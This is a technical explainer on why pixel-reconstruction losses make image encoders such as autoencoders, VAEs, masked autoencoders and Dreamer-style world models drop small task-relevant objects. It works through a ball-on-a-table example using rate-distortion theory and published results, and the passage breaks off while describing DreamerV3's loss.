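# How pixel-reconstruction losses divide latent capacity among the features of a scene

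## Encoders, latent codes and pixel losses

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, the latent code, which is usually far shorter than the image's list of pixel values. Robots, game-playing agents and image classifiers work from such codes because a short list is easier to learn from than a raw picture. A common way to train an encoder is to pair it with a second network, the decoder, which computes a picture from the code alone. Training adjusts both networks until the decoded picture resembles the original. The code can hold only a limited amount of information, so some parts of the scene are lost. Which parts are lost depends on the training loss, the number that training minimizes. The usual loss compares the two pictures pixel by pixel.

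In an invented example, a robot has to drop a small ball into a cup, and its camera produces greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 in all. The ball covers about a dozen of them. After training, the decoded images show the table, the cup, the arm and the arm's shadow in the right places, but the ball is missing. These images score very well on the training loss because about 99.7% of their pixels are right, yet they are nearly useless to the robot. Researchers have reported real cases like this, including one in which a ping-pong ball vanished.

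The case is awkward because people often want an encoder to capture small objects. In *Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning*, Finn, Tan and colleagues (2015) trained one on a robot's camera images to supply the positions of task-relevant objects, which an engineer would otherwise have to build into the robot's description of its surroundings.

### The pixel loss

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, give the standard definition. An image x is a list of d pixel values. The encoder f maps it to a code of k numbers, with k much smaller than d, and the decoder g maps the code back to d pixel values, the reconstruction x̂ = g(f(x)). The layer of k numbers in the middle is the bottleneck. For one image the loss is

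L(x) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where i runs over all the pixel values, and training minimizes the average of L over the training images.

Every pixel has the same weight in this sum. The formula has no term for the task and doesn't distinguish the ball's pixels from any others. An object's contribution to the loss depends on how many pixels it covers and how large the error is on each.

A small object can contribute very little to a pixel loss. Suppose a 64 × 64 image shows a ball that covers 12 pixels. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the ball differs from the table behind it by 0.5. Leaving out the ball adds 12 × 0.25 = 3 units of squared error. An error of 0.027 on every pixel, about seven steps on the usual scale of 256 grey levels, adds the same amount. A slight error in the room's lighting therefore counts as much as leaving out the ball, even if the ball is the only object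 that matters. Drawing the ball in the wrong place adds 6 units, 3 where the ball should be and 3 where it shouldn't. A decoder with poor information about the ball's position therefore gets a lower loss if it draws no ball at all.

*R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) describes the general concern that large, irrelevant parts of the image dominate the learning signal, so the model uses its capacity on them at the expense of small objects that are critical to the task. The loss alone doesn't explain this. Omitting the ball still adds three units of error, so an encoder with spare capacity would lower its loss by including it. The explanation requires a shortage of capacity as well as a loss that counts every pixel equally, and the kind of shortage differs between types of encoder.

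### Four families of encoder

In the plain autoencoder, the encoder maps each image to a single code, and the pixel loss is the entire training objective. The only explicit restriction on the code is its number of dimensions, k. If the encoder and decoder are both linear, the best solution is the one found by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Deep networks can capture curved structure that a linear method misses, but Bandeira and colleagues point out that training them generally reaches only a local minimum, so two autoencoders with the same architecture may keep different information. They also note that the encoder need not give similar images nearby codes.

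The variational autoencoder, or VAE, adds noise to the code and a charge for information. In the account given in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019), the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a spread sⱼ for each latent dimension j, and the code is a random draw from the bell curves that these numbers describe. The decoder's output is likewise the centre of a bell curve, with a spread σ on every pixel, the decoder noise. The loss is then, on average over the random draws,

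L = (1 / 2σ²) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² + β · KL, with KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + sⱼ² − ln sⱼ² − 1)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the distribution of codes for this particular image with a bell curve of mean 0 and spread 1, which is the same for all images. A dimension with μⱼ = 0 and sⱼ = 1 for every image has zero divergence and carries no information, since it produces the same noise for every image. For a dimension to be informative, its mean has to change with the image and its spread has to shrink. If the means vary across images with a variance of about 1 and the spread is 0.1, the dimension's divergence is 2.3 nats on average. Halving the spread adds another 0.69 nats, which is one bit.

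The factor β sets the weight of the KL penalty, and in the standard VAE it is 1. The trade-off between squared error and information also depends on the decoder noise σ. For a given σ, multiplying the whole loss by 2σ² leaves the best solution unchanged and gives the plain squared error plus 2βσ² times the KL term, so one nat of information adds as much to this loss as 2βσ² units of squared error. Raising β therefore has the same effect on the trade-off as raising the decoder noise. *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) makes the same connection between the balancing weight and the decoder's variance. Some VAEs learn σ along with their other parameters, so the weight 2βσ² changes during training. Averaging the squared error over 4,096 pixels instead of summing it also multiplies the relative weight of the KL term by 4,096, even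 if β stays the same.

In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut each image into square patches, remove 75% of them at random and pass only the rest to the encoder. A small decoder receives the encoded patches, along with placeholders marking the positions of the missing ones, and predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared error on the missing patches only. After training, they discard the decoder and run the encoder on whole images. Masked autoencoders have no narrow layer of the usual kind. The main encoder in the paper produces 1,024 numbers for each patch of 16 by 16 colour pixels, more than the 768 values in the patch itself. The task is difficult because so much of the image is missing, so counting the encoder's output dimensions is of little help in working out what it leaves out.

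A Dreamer-style world model adds time, actions and rewards. A world model is a network that predicts how an environment changes under an agent's actions, and Dreamer-style models make these predictions in latent codes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known version, DreamerV3. At each step, a recurrent network computes a memory state h from the previous state and the last action. The encoder combines h with the new image to produce a code z, a set of categorical variables that each take one of a fixed number of values. One network decodes the image from h and z, another predicts the reward from them, and a third predicts whether the episode continues. The part of the agent that chooses actions learns from sequences of latent states predicted by the model, without using pixels. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), all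 information about the observations has to pass through the model's hidden state. If h and z omit a ball, the sequences used to train the agent therefore contain no information about it.

DreamerV3 also has a KL penalty, but measures it against a learned guess. A further network guesses z from h before the image arrives, and the penalty is the gap between that guess and the code computed with the image. The penalty therefore grows with the information the image adds to the prediction. DreamerV3 applies it twice, with weight 1 to train the guess to match the code and with weight 0.1 to push the code towards the guess. Neither copy has any effect while the gap is below 1 nat, so the code can take in a small amount of new information at each step without penalty. The reward predictor can also lead the code to include a small object, because an error about the ball may cause an error in the predicted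 reward, however few pixels the ball covers.

Hafner and colleagues write that earlier world models needed a strong penalty for complex 3D scenes, which are full of detail that is useless for control, and a weak one for games in which single pixels matter. They report that the free nat and the small weight together resolve this conflict between backgrounds and small details, with one setting for all their tasks. On 14 tasks, they also stopped either the reconstruction loss or the reward and value predictions from shaping the codes, and found that performance depended mainly on reconstruction. This is the best reason not to dismiss the pixel loss. Whatever it does to small objects, it supplies most of what these agents learn about their surroundings.

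### Latent capacity

Latent capacity is the amount of information about the image that a code can carry. The code's size, noise in the code, and a penalty on the information it carries can each limit this capacity.

The size of a latent code is its number of dimensions. A code of m categorical variables with c possible values each can hold at most m · log₂ c bits. A code of k real numbers has no such limit in principle, since a single number with unlimited digits could encode the entire image. Actual networks can't pack and unpack digits like that, so a smaller k does reduce how much information the code can hold, but k alone doesn't determine by how many bits.

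Noise erases the finer digits of a latent value. A dimension whose values spread over a range of about 1, with noise of about 0.1, can distinguish about ten levels. Noise limits capacity in this way only if the range is also limited. Bandeira and colleagues remark that without the KL term, a VAE could place each image at a very distant, narrow point of the latent space, where noise would do it no harm.

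The KL penalty is the subtlest of these limits. It sets no fixed cap on how much information the code can hold, but the code holds a piece of information only if the resulting reduction in squared error exceeds the added penalty. A feature can therefore be left out even when whole dimensions are unused. An experiment can distinguish this limit from a limit on size. If the ball is missing because the code has too few dimensions, adding more should bring it back. If the penalty keeps it out, extra dimensions should do nothing, and lowering the penalty's weight, β, should help.

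An encoder may also miss a feature because training stopped too early, which can look like too little capacity even if the latent code has ample room. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) found that autoencoders learn the directions of large pixel variance first and those of smaller variance late.

### Absent, weakly weighted or not drawn

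The code may still hold information about the ball when the ball is missing from the decoded picture. The interpretation of much of the evidence on vanishing objects depends on whether the object is missing from the code or only from the picture.

The ball may be absent from the code, in which case moving it across the table, with everything else fixed, doesn't change the code (or, in a VAE, the distribution of codes). No network can then find the ball from the code alone, so a better decoder won't help.

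The code may also contain the ball's position but give it little weight. Suppose that moving the ball shifts the code by a distance of 0.05, while switching on a lamp shifts it by 3. A linear probe, which is a linear model trained on frozen codes to predict some fact about the scene, could still recover the ball's position by multiplying the small signal by a large number, provided that noise doesn't swamp it. A method that compares codes by distance would register little besides the lamp, whose effect on squared distance is 3,600 times as large.

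The ball can also be missing from the reconstruction when the code contains information about its position. The decoder may be too small or undertrained, or it may be correctly minimizing squared error. If the code only narrows the ball's position to the left half of the table, the best prediction for each pixel is its average over all the possible positions. The ball then becomes a smear too faint to see, and the table looks empty.

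A decoded image can show that the code contains the ball's position, but not that the code lacks it. If the ball appears in the right place in new images, the code must contain its position, because the decoder has no other source. If the ball does not appear, the code may lack the position or the decoder may be poor, so someone has to train a probe on the code. If the probe recovers the position, the code contains it. A linear probe that fails leaves some doubt, since the position may be encoded in a form that only a nonlinear model can read. To measure how much weight the code gives the ball, one compares the codes of image pairs that differ only in the ball.

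The total reconstruction error can't replace these tests. Balestriero and LeCun report models with the same reconstruction error whose accuracy on Imagenet-10, a task of sorting photographs into ten classes, ranged from 50% to almost 90%. A related result from Kaiming He and colleagues suggests that an encoder's output can hold information in a form that a linear probe can't easily use. When they deepened the decoder from one block of layers to eight, the accuracy of a linear probe on the encoder's output rose from 65.5% to 73.5% on ImageNet. Accuracy after fine-tuning, which trains the encoder further on the labelled task, rose only from 84.8% to 84.9%. Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so this doesn't prove that the frozen codes held the same information in both cases. Both results also concern the class of a photograph, which usually depends on far more than a dozen pixels, so they are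 more a warning about how to measure what a code holds than direct evidence about small objects.

The distinction matters most when an agent compares codes directly. For example, an agent may be given a goal embedding, which is the latent code of an image of the desired outcome, and try to make the code of what its camera sees match it. If the code omits the ball, an image with the ball in the cup and one with the ball on the floor give the same goal embedding, so the agent has no reason to prefer one outcome to the other.

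## What theory predicts about which features are kept

When latent capacity is limited, an encoder trained on squared error can best reduce its loss by keeping the features that remove the most error per unit of capacity. In simple models, this ranking can be calculated exactly, and a slight extension of the ball example is enough to illustrate it.

As before, the images have 64 by 64 grey pixels, and the ball covers 12 of them at a contrast of 0.5. The ball is equally likely to be in any of 4,096 positions, and if it leaves the image at one edge, it reappears at the opposite edge. This wrap-around is unrealistic, but it keeps the sums simple. The only other thing that varies is the light from an unsteady lamp in the room, which raises and lowers the brightness of all the pixels together, with a standard deviation of 0.05 (about 13 of 256 grey levels).

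Leaving out the ball still adds 3 units of squared error. Leaving out the lamp adds 4,096 × 0.0025 = 10.24 units on average, more than three times as much. These totals don't determine which feature gets into the code, because the lamp and the ball need very different amounts of capacity.

### Linear autoencoders

Each image is a point in a space with 4,096 axes, one per pixel. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of changes to the pixels, such as "every pixel slightly brighter". A linear autoencoder with k latent dimensions can only add varying amounts of k such patterns to an average image. Its squared error is the variance of the images along all the directions it leaves out, so it minimizes the error by keeping the k directions along which the images vary most, called the principal components. Projecting onto these components gives the smallest squared reconstruction error of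 any orthogonal linear projection, as Tipping and Bishop (1999) state in *Probabilistic principal component analysis*. Each latent dimension may mix several components, but the autoencoder keeps the space they span. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, trace this result to work by Baldi and Hornik in 1989.

Brightness changes all pixels equally, so its entire variance of 10.24 lies along a single direction, and one latent number captures it completely.

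The ball has no such pattern of its own, since each position gives a different picture. If every position is equally likely, its principal components are waves, or light and dark stripes of various widths and angles that run across the whole image. Each wave covers all 4,096 pixels, so it overlaps little with a 12-pixel ball. The ball's contrasts add up to 12 × 0.5 = 6, so its variance along any one wave is at most 6²/4,096, or about 0.0088. The ball's total variance of 2.99 (the average image accounts for the rest of the 3.0) must therefore spread over at least 340 directions.

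A linear autoencoder with 32 latent dimensions would use one for brightness. The other 31 could recover at most 0.27 of the ball's 2.99 units, about 9%, and the decoded image would show a faint smear. The 9% figure assumes that the scene is otherwise empty. Consider a barely visible shadow that covers 100 pixels and whose darkness varies with a standard deviation of 0.01, or two and a half grey levels. Its variance along one direction is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, which ranks it above each of the ball's directions.

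Balestriero and LeCun prove that reconstruction and a labelled task have the same best linear code of k numbers only if the top k directions of variation in the images and in the labels span the same space. If the label is the ball's position, a one-number code fails this condition, because the top direction in the images is brightness.

### Dividing bits between directions

A latent number can also hold a feature at low precision, so for a code with limited information one has to ask how many bits each direction should get. Rate–distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression, answers this for quantities that follow a bell curve. Cover and Thomas, in *Rate Distortion Theory*, derive the smallest average squared error D that R bits can achieve for such a quantity with variance v:

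D = v · 2^(−2R)

If the lamp's drift follows a bell curve, each bit cuts its error by a factor of four. The first four bits lower the error from 10.24 to 2.56, 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04, which are reductions of 7.68, 1.92, 0.48 and 0.12 units. These figures are limits that codes approach only by compressing many images together. Cover and Thomas note that an ordinary one-bit code for a single value leaves about 36% of the variance instead of 25%, so the first bit would reduce the error by about 6.5 units.

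When several independent directions share a limited amount of information, the total error falls if some information is moved from one direction to another where it would reduce the error more. At the optimum, all the directions that receive any information therefore have the same remaining error. Cover and Thomas call the procedure for finding this split reverse water-filling. Each direction whose variance is above a chosen water level gets enough bits to bring its error down to that level, and the other directions get none. At a level of 0.01, brightness gets ½ log₂(10.24/0.01) = 5 bits. The ball's directions get none, since their largest variance is 0.0088.

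The theorem applies to independent, normally distributed variables, but the latent values of a deep network need not be independent or normally distributed. *A Theoretical Framework for Rate-Distortion Limits in Learned Image Compression* (2026) still applies water-filling to them as an approximation. It argues that training on pixel error pushes the networks towards latent values that are uncorrelated and whose errors cause pixel errors of the same size.

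### The threshold in a linear VAE

In a VAE, the price that the KL penalty puts on information determines the water level. Take a direction with variance v and let D be the squared error that remains along it. By the formula above, the code needs at least ½ ln(v/D) nats for this direction, so its share of the VAE loss is

D / (2σ²) + (β/2) · ln(v/D)

where σ is the decoder noise and β the weight of the KL penalty. The slope of this expression in D is 1/(2σ²) − β/(2D), which is zero at D = βσ². The water level is therefore βσ². A direction with more variance than this gets ½ ln(v/βσ²) nats. For a direction with less, any information costs more than it saves. *Quantitative Understanding of VAE as a Non-linearly Scaled Isometric Embedding* (2020) makes the same identification of the VAE loss with the cost that engineers minimize when they design image compressors.

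A linear VAE can reach this optimum with an actual encoder and decoder. The proof uses probabilistic PCA, Tipping and Bishop's model in which each image is a weighted sum of a few patterns plus equal noise on every pixel. In their solution, the strength of each pattern is √(v − σ²), which shrinks to zero as the variance v falls to the noise variance σ². Lucas and colleagues proved that the best linear VAE with β = 1 has this same solution. If σ² is fixed above a direction's variance, the VAE leaves that direction out and treats the variation as noise. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (Wang and Ziyin, 2022) extended the result to any β and showed that the VAE uses a direction exactly when v > βσ². Otherwise the latent dimension carries no information, which is usually called posterior collapse.

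Wang and Ziyin's threshold stays the same whether or not the encoder can learn the spread of its own codes, and it doesn't depend on the variance of the fixed bell curve in the KL term. They also point out that having too few dimensions removes the weakest directions and leaves the others intact, whereas a large βσ² removes the weak ones and also shrinks those that remain. If the KL penalty makes a VAE omit the ball, the VAE should therefore also reproduce the lamp a little less exactly.

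With β = 1 and σ = 0.1, the threshold in the example is 0.01. Brightness is far above it and gets 3.5 nats. All of the ball's directions are below it, so the linear VAE drops the ball, even if thousands of latent dimensions are unused. At σ = 0.05 the threshold is 0.0025 and the strongest waves enter the code, each with at most 0.63 nats. As σ falls further, the ball appears as a blur that gradually sharpens.

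The result depends on σ staying fixed. Tipping and Bishop showed that the best-fitting σ² is the average variance of the directions left out. If only brightness is in the code, that average is 2.99/4,095 = 0.0007, well below the variance of the ball's strongest waves, so a linear VAE with spare dimensions that learns σ would start to include those waves. Lucas and colleagues conclude that learning σ is necessary for a full latent code, and note that many public VAE programs fix σ² at 1. Wang and Ziyin prove that with a learned σ and β = 1 the entire code still collapses on some datasets, and recommend learning σ and setting β below 1. The two papers disagree about how to prevent collapse, but in both the noise variance sets the threshold.

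Whether the model keeps a direction in the data depends on its total variance, including noise in the images. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs* (2023) analyses noisy data with a few signal directions, and absorbs the decoder variance into β. A direction collapses when β exceeds the signal variance plus the noise variance, and the model is most accurate when β equals the noise variance alone. Noise in camera images can therefore keep a direction from collapsing without making it more informative about the scene.

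Deep VAEs roughly follow the linear prediction. Wang and Ziyin trained small nonlinear VAEs with five latent dimensions on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The theory predicted that the dimensions would collapse one after another as β passed 2.57, 2.84, 3.25, 3.74 and 5.12. The networks collapsed completely at around β = 5, and the digits they generated became more blurred and more alike as β approached that value. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) likewise reports that collapse becomes complete when decoder noise exceeds the data's largest principal variance, with tests on photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 grey pixels.

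Lucas and colleagues varied the fixed noise variance in a deeper VAE with 200 latent dimensions, also trained on MNIST. They counted a dimension as collapsed if its KL divergence was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of the images. The share of collapsed dimensions was 90% at σ² = 10, 27% at 1, 3% at 0.1 and 0% at 0.01. They had transformed the pixel values first, so these variances aren't on the same scale as those in the ball example. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, the shares at the same four variances were 81%, 3%, 33% and 0%. The information in the CelebA codes rose steadily as the variance fell, from 56 to 1,624 nats, so the number of collapsed dimensions is not a reliable measure of how much information a deep network keeps.

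### Nonlinear codes

A linear decoder needs hundreds of patterns to draw the ball because it can only add fixed pictures together. A nonlinear decoder can take two coordinates and draw the ball there. The position is one of 4,096 possibilities, so encoding it takes log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits, or 8.3 nats.

Wagner and Ballé (2020), in *Neural Networks Optimally Compress the Sawbridge*, studied a simpler signal with the same property. The sawbridge is a line that climbs steadily and drops by 1 at a random point. The location of the drop describes the signal completely, but its variance spreads over infinitely many principal components, so no finite linear code can reproduce it exactly. In the best code, each additional bit halves the error. Once the error is small, a compressor based on principal components has to double its number of bits to halve the error. Wagner and Ballé found that neural networks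 trained by ordinary gradient descent reached the optimum. A network can therefore encode some features accurately with far fewer bits than a linear code needs.

In the example, 12 bits for the ball's position reduce the error by 3.0 units, an average of 0.25 per bit. The first three bits for the lamp's brightness each reduce it by more than that (7.68, 1.92 and 0.48), and the fourth reduces it by less (0.12). An encoder limited to a few bits would therefore use all of them for the lamp, and one with 15 bits would use three for the lamp and 12 for the ball.

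Each bit about the ball's position reduces the loss by 0.25 units on average, but later bits reduce it much more than early ones. Knowing which half of the image the ball is in takes one bit and reduces the loss by less than 0.01 units, because the decoder can only brighten or darken that whole half very slightly. The first six bits narrow the position to 64 possibilities and reduce the loss by at most 0.56 units, while the last six reduce it by at least 2.4. Rough knowledge of a small object's position therefore does little to reduce a pixel loss. For the lamp, by contrast, the first bit reduces the loss most.

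The best code for a nonlinear VAE includes a feature if doing so improves the reconstruction term by more nats than it adds to the KL term. With β = 1 and a decoder standard deviation of σ = 1, including the ball improves the reconstruction term by 3.0/(2 × 1) = 1.5 nats and adds 8.3 to the KL term, so the best code leaves it out. With σ = 0.1, the improvement is 3.0/(2 × 0.01) = 150 nats for the same 8.3, so the best code includes it. The break-even point is σ = 0.42. The linear VAE drops the ball at any σ above 0.094, so between 0.094 and 0.42 a linear analysis predicts a missing ball, but a good nonlinear network should keep it.

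Averaging the squared error over the pixels instead of summing it can have a much larger effect than any of these settings. With σ and β both 1, the ball is then worth 0.0004 nats, and even the lamp is below the threshold. The ball would be worth including only if β were less than about 0.00004.

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) describes a nonlinear model trained to draw images of single shapes from their true position, scale, shape and rotation, through a bottleneck whose capacity was gradually increased. Below 5 nats, the bottleneck carried only position, and the pictures were blurred. The model began to encode scale at 7.3 nats, shape at 15.4 and rotation at 23.8. Position probably came first because these shapes, unlike a tiny ball, are large enough that misplacing one gets many pixels wrong and even a rough position reduces the error.

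*Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces* (2018) trained a β-VAE on images of two balls of different sizes. The balls moved independently and were not labelled in the data, yet the β-VAE usually put their positions into separate latent variables. The paper explains that leaving out the larger ball increases the reconstruction loss more, so the network encodes it first and the smaller one when capacity allows. This explanation fits the theory well, but the order of encoding is inferred from the observed separation.

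### What decides a feature's rank

The same sums work for other features. The table shows how much error the best code for each one removes, and at what cost.

| Feature of the scene | Squared error removed | Bits | Error removed per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp, first bit | 7.68 | 1 | 7.68 |
| Textured background that shifts as a whole to any of 4,096 positions | 41 | 12 | 3.4 |
| Ball of 12 pixels, either in the cup or at one spot on the floor | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
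| Ball of 48 pixels, anywhere | 11.9 | 12 | 1.0 |
| Lamp, third bit | 0.48 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Ball of 12 pixels, anywhere | 3.0 | 12 | 0.25 |
| Ball of 12 pixels at a contrast of 0.1, anywhere | 0.12 | 12 | 0.01 |
| Independent flicker on every pixel | 31 | 4,096 | 0.0075 |
| Background that never changes | 0 | 0 | – |

Encoding a ball reduces the loss in proportion to the ball's area and to the square of its contrast with the background. Doubling the diameter therefore makes the reduction four times as large. Lowering the contrast from 0.5 to 0.1, with no change in size, makes it 25 times smaller.

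Encoding a feature reduces the loss only if the feature varies, but the more ways it can vary, the more bits it takes to describe. Encoding a ball that is always either in the cup or at one spot on the floor reduces the loss six times as much per bit as encoding a ball that could be anywhere. The two-position ball also suits a linear code, because its two images differ by a single pattern with a variance of 1.5. How well an encoder keeps an object therefore depends on both the object and its range of positions in the training images.

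Backgrounds appear at both ends of the table. The shifting texture and the flickering pixels both vary by a standard deviation of 0.1 at every pixel, and each would add 41 units of error if the code left it out. The texture ranks far above the ball because its shift takes only 12 bits to describe, while the flicker ranks far below the ball because it has to be described pixel by pixel. Morihira and colleagues' concern about large, irrelevant regions therefore applies to backgrounds that change in a coordinated way, as when the camera moves, the light changes or the same robot works in several rooms. Random detail such as film grain has low priority in a nonlinear code, however much of the image it fills.

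A background that is the same in every image, even a detailed one such as a wall behind the robot, takes up no latent capacity, because the decoder can store it in its weights. Wang and Ziyin show that, in the linear case, adding trainable offsets to the networks has the same effect as subtracting the average image from the data.

The loss determines what counts as error. *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents* (2026) explains that directions that matter more under a given loss get less noise in the latent code and so carry more information. It also notes that the total rate doesn't show how information is divided among directions. Under the pixel loss, a shadow and a ball would rank equally if they had the same figures in the table.

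### Where the theory stops

The ranking affects which features are kept only when capacity is short. At σ = 0.1, the best nonlinear code in the example needs only 17 bits, 5 for the lamp and 12 for the ball, and encoding the ball lowers the reconstruction loss by 18 times as much as it raises the rate term. If a VAE with these settings and a few spare latent dimensions still failed to encode the ball, the pixel loss would be a poor explanation.

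Alternatively, training may not have found the best solution. The theory describes the lowest point of the loss, and Wang and Ziyin acknowledge that it leaves out how gradient descent gets there. Lucas and colleagues showed that this matters by training VAEs on CelebA with a learned noise variance, σ², that started at different values. Runs that started at 10 and 0.001 ended at almost the same variance, 0.096 and 0.104. The threshold was therefore nearly the same in both, yet 53% of the latent dimensions had collapsed in the first and none in the second.

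Small objects may be especially prone to this problem. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, for a high-capacity encoder, the linear analysis holds at the start of training for any decoder, and throughout training if the decoder is linear. A network therefore starts in the regime where the ball's variance is spread over hundreds of directions, with little in each. To leave this regime, the encoder and decoder must together learn a precise code for position, and the first six of its twelve bits provide less than a fifth of the total reduction in loss. Training could easily stall before the code gets that far, even if the finished code would reduce the loss by many times the amount needed to justify its bits.

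The architecture can also prevent a network from using the best code. Bhadane, Wagner and Ballé (2022), in *Do Neural Networks Compress Manifolds Optimally?*, tested two signals whose positions form a closed loop, like those of the wrap-around ball. One was a point on a circle, and the other was a ramp shifted by a random amount, wrapping around at the ends. The best code for either is its position on the loop. The trained networks matched the best possible compression when the code was coarse, but not when it was precise. A code that gives each position on a loop its own place on a line must jump somewhere, and a neural network of this kind is a continuous function, which cannot jump. The networks approximated the jump with a steep slope, and positions on the slope were reconstructed incorrectly. A second latent dimension solved the problem for the circle but hardly helped with the ramp.

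This difficulty doesn't affect the position of a ball on a real table, but it does affect the angle of a tool that can turn through a full circle, because the angle wraps around. An encoder might record that angle badly even when it has spare bits.

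## How masking, time and reward change the ranking

The ranking so far assumes that the encoder receives one whole image and that the loss counts every pixel. Masked autoencoders hide most of the image from the encoder, which reduces the benefit of encoding a small object. Dreamer-style models take in a sequence of images and also predict rewards, and both of these can increase that benefit.

### Masked autoencoders

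He and colleagues choose the hidden patches uniformly at random, so an image of 14 by 14 patches has 147 hidden and 49 visible. They say they score only the hidden patches because including all the pixels in the loss made classification slightly less accurate. As a result, the decoder's output in their pictures is worse on the visible patches, which the loss excludes.

Suppose a ball lies entirely inside one patch. In a quarter of the training images, that patch is visible and the encoder receives the ball's exact position, but the loss ignores the patch, so passing the position to the decoder doesn't lower the loss. In the other three quarters, the patch is hidden. The loss then includes the ball, but the encoder receives no information about where in the patch it is, so the best prediction is a faint average over the possible positions. Keeping the position of a visible ball therefore barely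 lowers the loss, unless the ball affects its surroundings, for example by casting a shadow into the next patch or holding a gripper's fingers apart.

Encoding the unsteady lamp lowers the masked loss much more than encoding the ball, because a single visible patch reveals the brightness of the room, which improves the prediction in all 147 hidden patches. The same is true of a background texture that shifts as a whole. Masking therefore favours features that appear in many places at once, even when capacity is plentiful. A plain autoencoder with spare capacity would lower its loss by encoding the ball, but a masked autoencoder mostly wouldn't.

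The argument implies only that the training signal for the ball's position is weak. The encoder's output is large and has no information penalty, so the position may remain in the code because nothing removes it.

An object that crosses patch borders gets a stronger signal. If it covers parts of four patches, and each is hidden with probability 0.75, all four are hidden in 0.75⁴ or about 32% of the images. All four are visible in 0.4%. In the remaining 68%, the encoder sees some of the object and the loss counts the rest, so encoding where the visible part lies helps the decoder to complete it. (Hiding exactly 147 of 196 patches, instead of drawing each one independently, changes the 32% to 31%.)

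Even a tiny ball sometimes crosses a patch border. If the 12-pixel ball is a 4 by 4 square without its corners, in a 64 by 64 image with 8 by 8 patches, it fits inside one patch in 39% of its positions, touches two in 47%, and touches three or four in 14%. With masking, the ball is partly visible and partly hidden in about 26% of training images, or 14% with 16 by 16 patches. These images provide some signal, but only from balls that cross a border, and a network may not apply what it learns from them to a ball in the middle of a patch.

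He and colleagues also trained the decoder to predict normalised pixels. For each hidden patch, they subtracted the mean of its pixels and divided by their standard deviation. This per-patch normalisation removes the lamp from the target, because a uniform change in brightness shifts all the pixels of a patch equally. It also removes most of the penalty for low contrast. On a perfectly plain table, a patch containing a ball has the same variance after normalisation whether the ball's contrast is 0.5 or 0.1. In the ordinary loss, the variance is 25 times greater at the higher contrast.

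"Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners" describes per-patch normalisation as enhancing contrast locally, and reports that it slightly improved classification. But normalisation also scales a patch that shows only camera noise to unit variance, so noise on a bare table counts as much in the loss as a ball. It changes only how much a hidden patch weighs in the loss, and the encoder still can't guess what is in that patch.

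### Masking features instead of pixels

Seo, Hafner and colleagues (2022), in *Masked World Models for Visual Control*, encountered this problem in simulated robotics. They trained masked autoencoders on images of a robot arm pulling a coffee cup and inserting a peg. The reconstructions often failed to place the cup or the block correctly inside hidden patches. Smaller patches would leave part of each object visible more often, but they would also require more computation, which in a transformer, the network they used, grows with the square of the number of patches.

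One solution is to mask features instead of pixels. Three convolutional layers first turn a 64 by 64 colour image into an 8 by 8 grid of features, each a list of 256 numbers. The method hides 75% of these features, a transformer encodes the rest, and a decoder reconstructs the image. Because no pixels are masked directly, the loss covers all of them.

The convolutions spread each object over several features. Each layer combines neighbourhoods of 4 by 4 and halves the resolution, so a final feature depends on a region of 22 by 22 pixels, although neighbouring features are only 8 pixels apart. Every pixel away from the edges of the image therefore influences between four and nine features. The chance that all of them are hidden is about 32% for four features and 8% for nine. A small ball usually leaves some trace in the features that are not hidden, and encoding that trace reduces the loss,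 which always includes the ball's pixels.

On three manipulation tasks, masking convolutional features worked much better than masking pixels. Seo and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on ImageNet classification, where the two did about equally well. The difference makes sense if the benefit comes from fine detail, which a photograph's class rarely depends on. But their method also computes the loss on every pixel, unlike an ordinary masked autoencoder, so the convolutions may not explain the whole improvement. Masking 75% of the features worked better than masking 25%, 50% or 90%. Seo and colleagues attribute the worse results at 25% and 50% to the network finding shortcuts when too much is visible.

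Seo and colleagues also trained the autoencoder to predict the task's reward from the visible features. Both versions in the masking comparison included reward prediction, and performance dropped significantly without it. To test its effect on the codes, they froze autoencoders trained on a pushing task and fitted a regression model to predict the simulator's state variables from the codes. The error was consistently lower for codes trained with reward prediction, even on a pick-and-place task that the autoencoder had never seen. They call these variables proprioceptive, meaning that they describe the robot's own posture and movement, so this is better evidence about the arm than about the object it pushes.

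The system has a second stage, a Dreamer-style model that learns to predict the frozen codes instead of pixels. In one task the arm has to reach a red block among blocks of other colours. The autoencoder's reconstructions showed all the blocks, but the second stage's predictions left out the blue and orange ones. The omission was harmless and even useful here, but it shows that an object can be in the image code and still be absent from the states that an agent learns from.

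### The loss in DreamerV3

For one time step, the loss that Hafner and colleagues give for DreamerV3 amounts to

L = −ln p(x | h, z) − ln p(r | h, z) − ln p(c | h, z) + 1 · max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p]) + 0.1 · max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

The first three terms are the prediction losses for the image x, the reward r and the continuation of the episode, c. The last two are copies of the KL penalty, where q is the distribution of codes computed with the image and p is the distribution predicted without it. The symbol sg, for "stop-gradient", marks a quantity that training treats as fixed, so only the copy with weight 0.1 acts on the current code. Each nat of new information beyond the free one therefore adds 0.1 to the penalty that the encoder is trained to reduce, although it can add 1.1 to the total loss.

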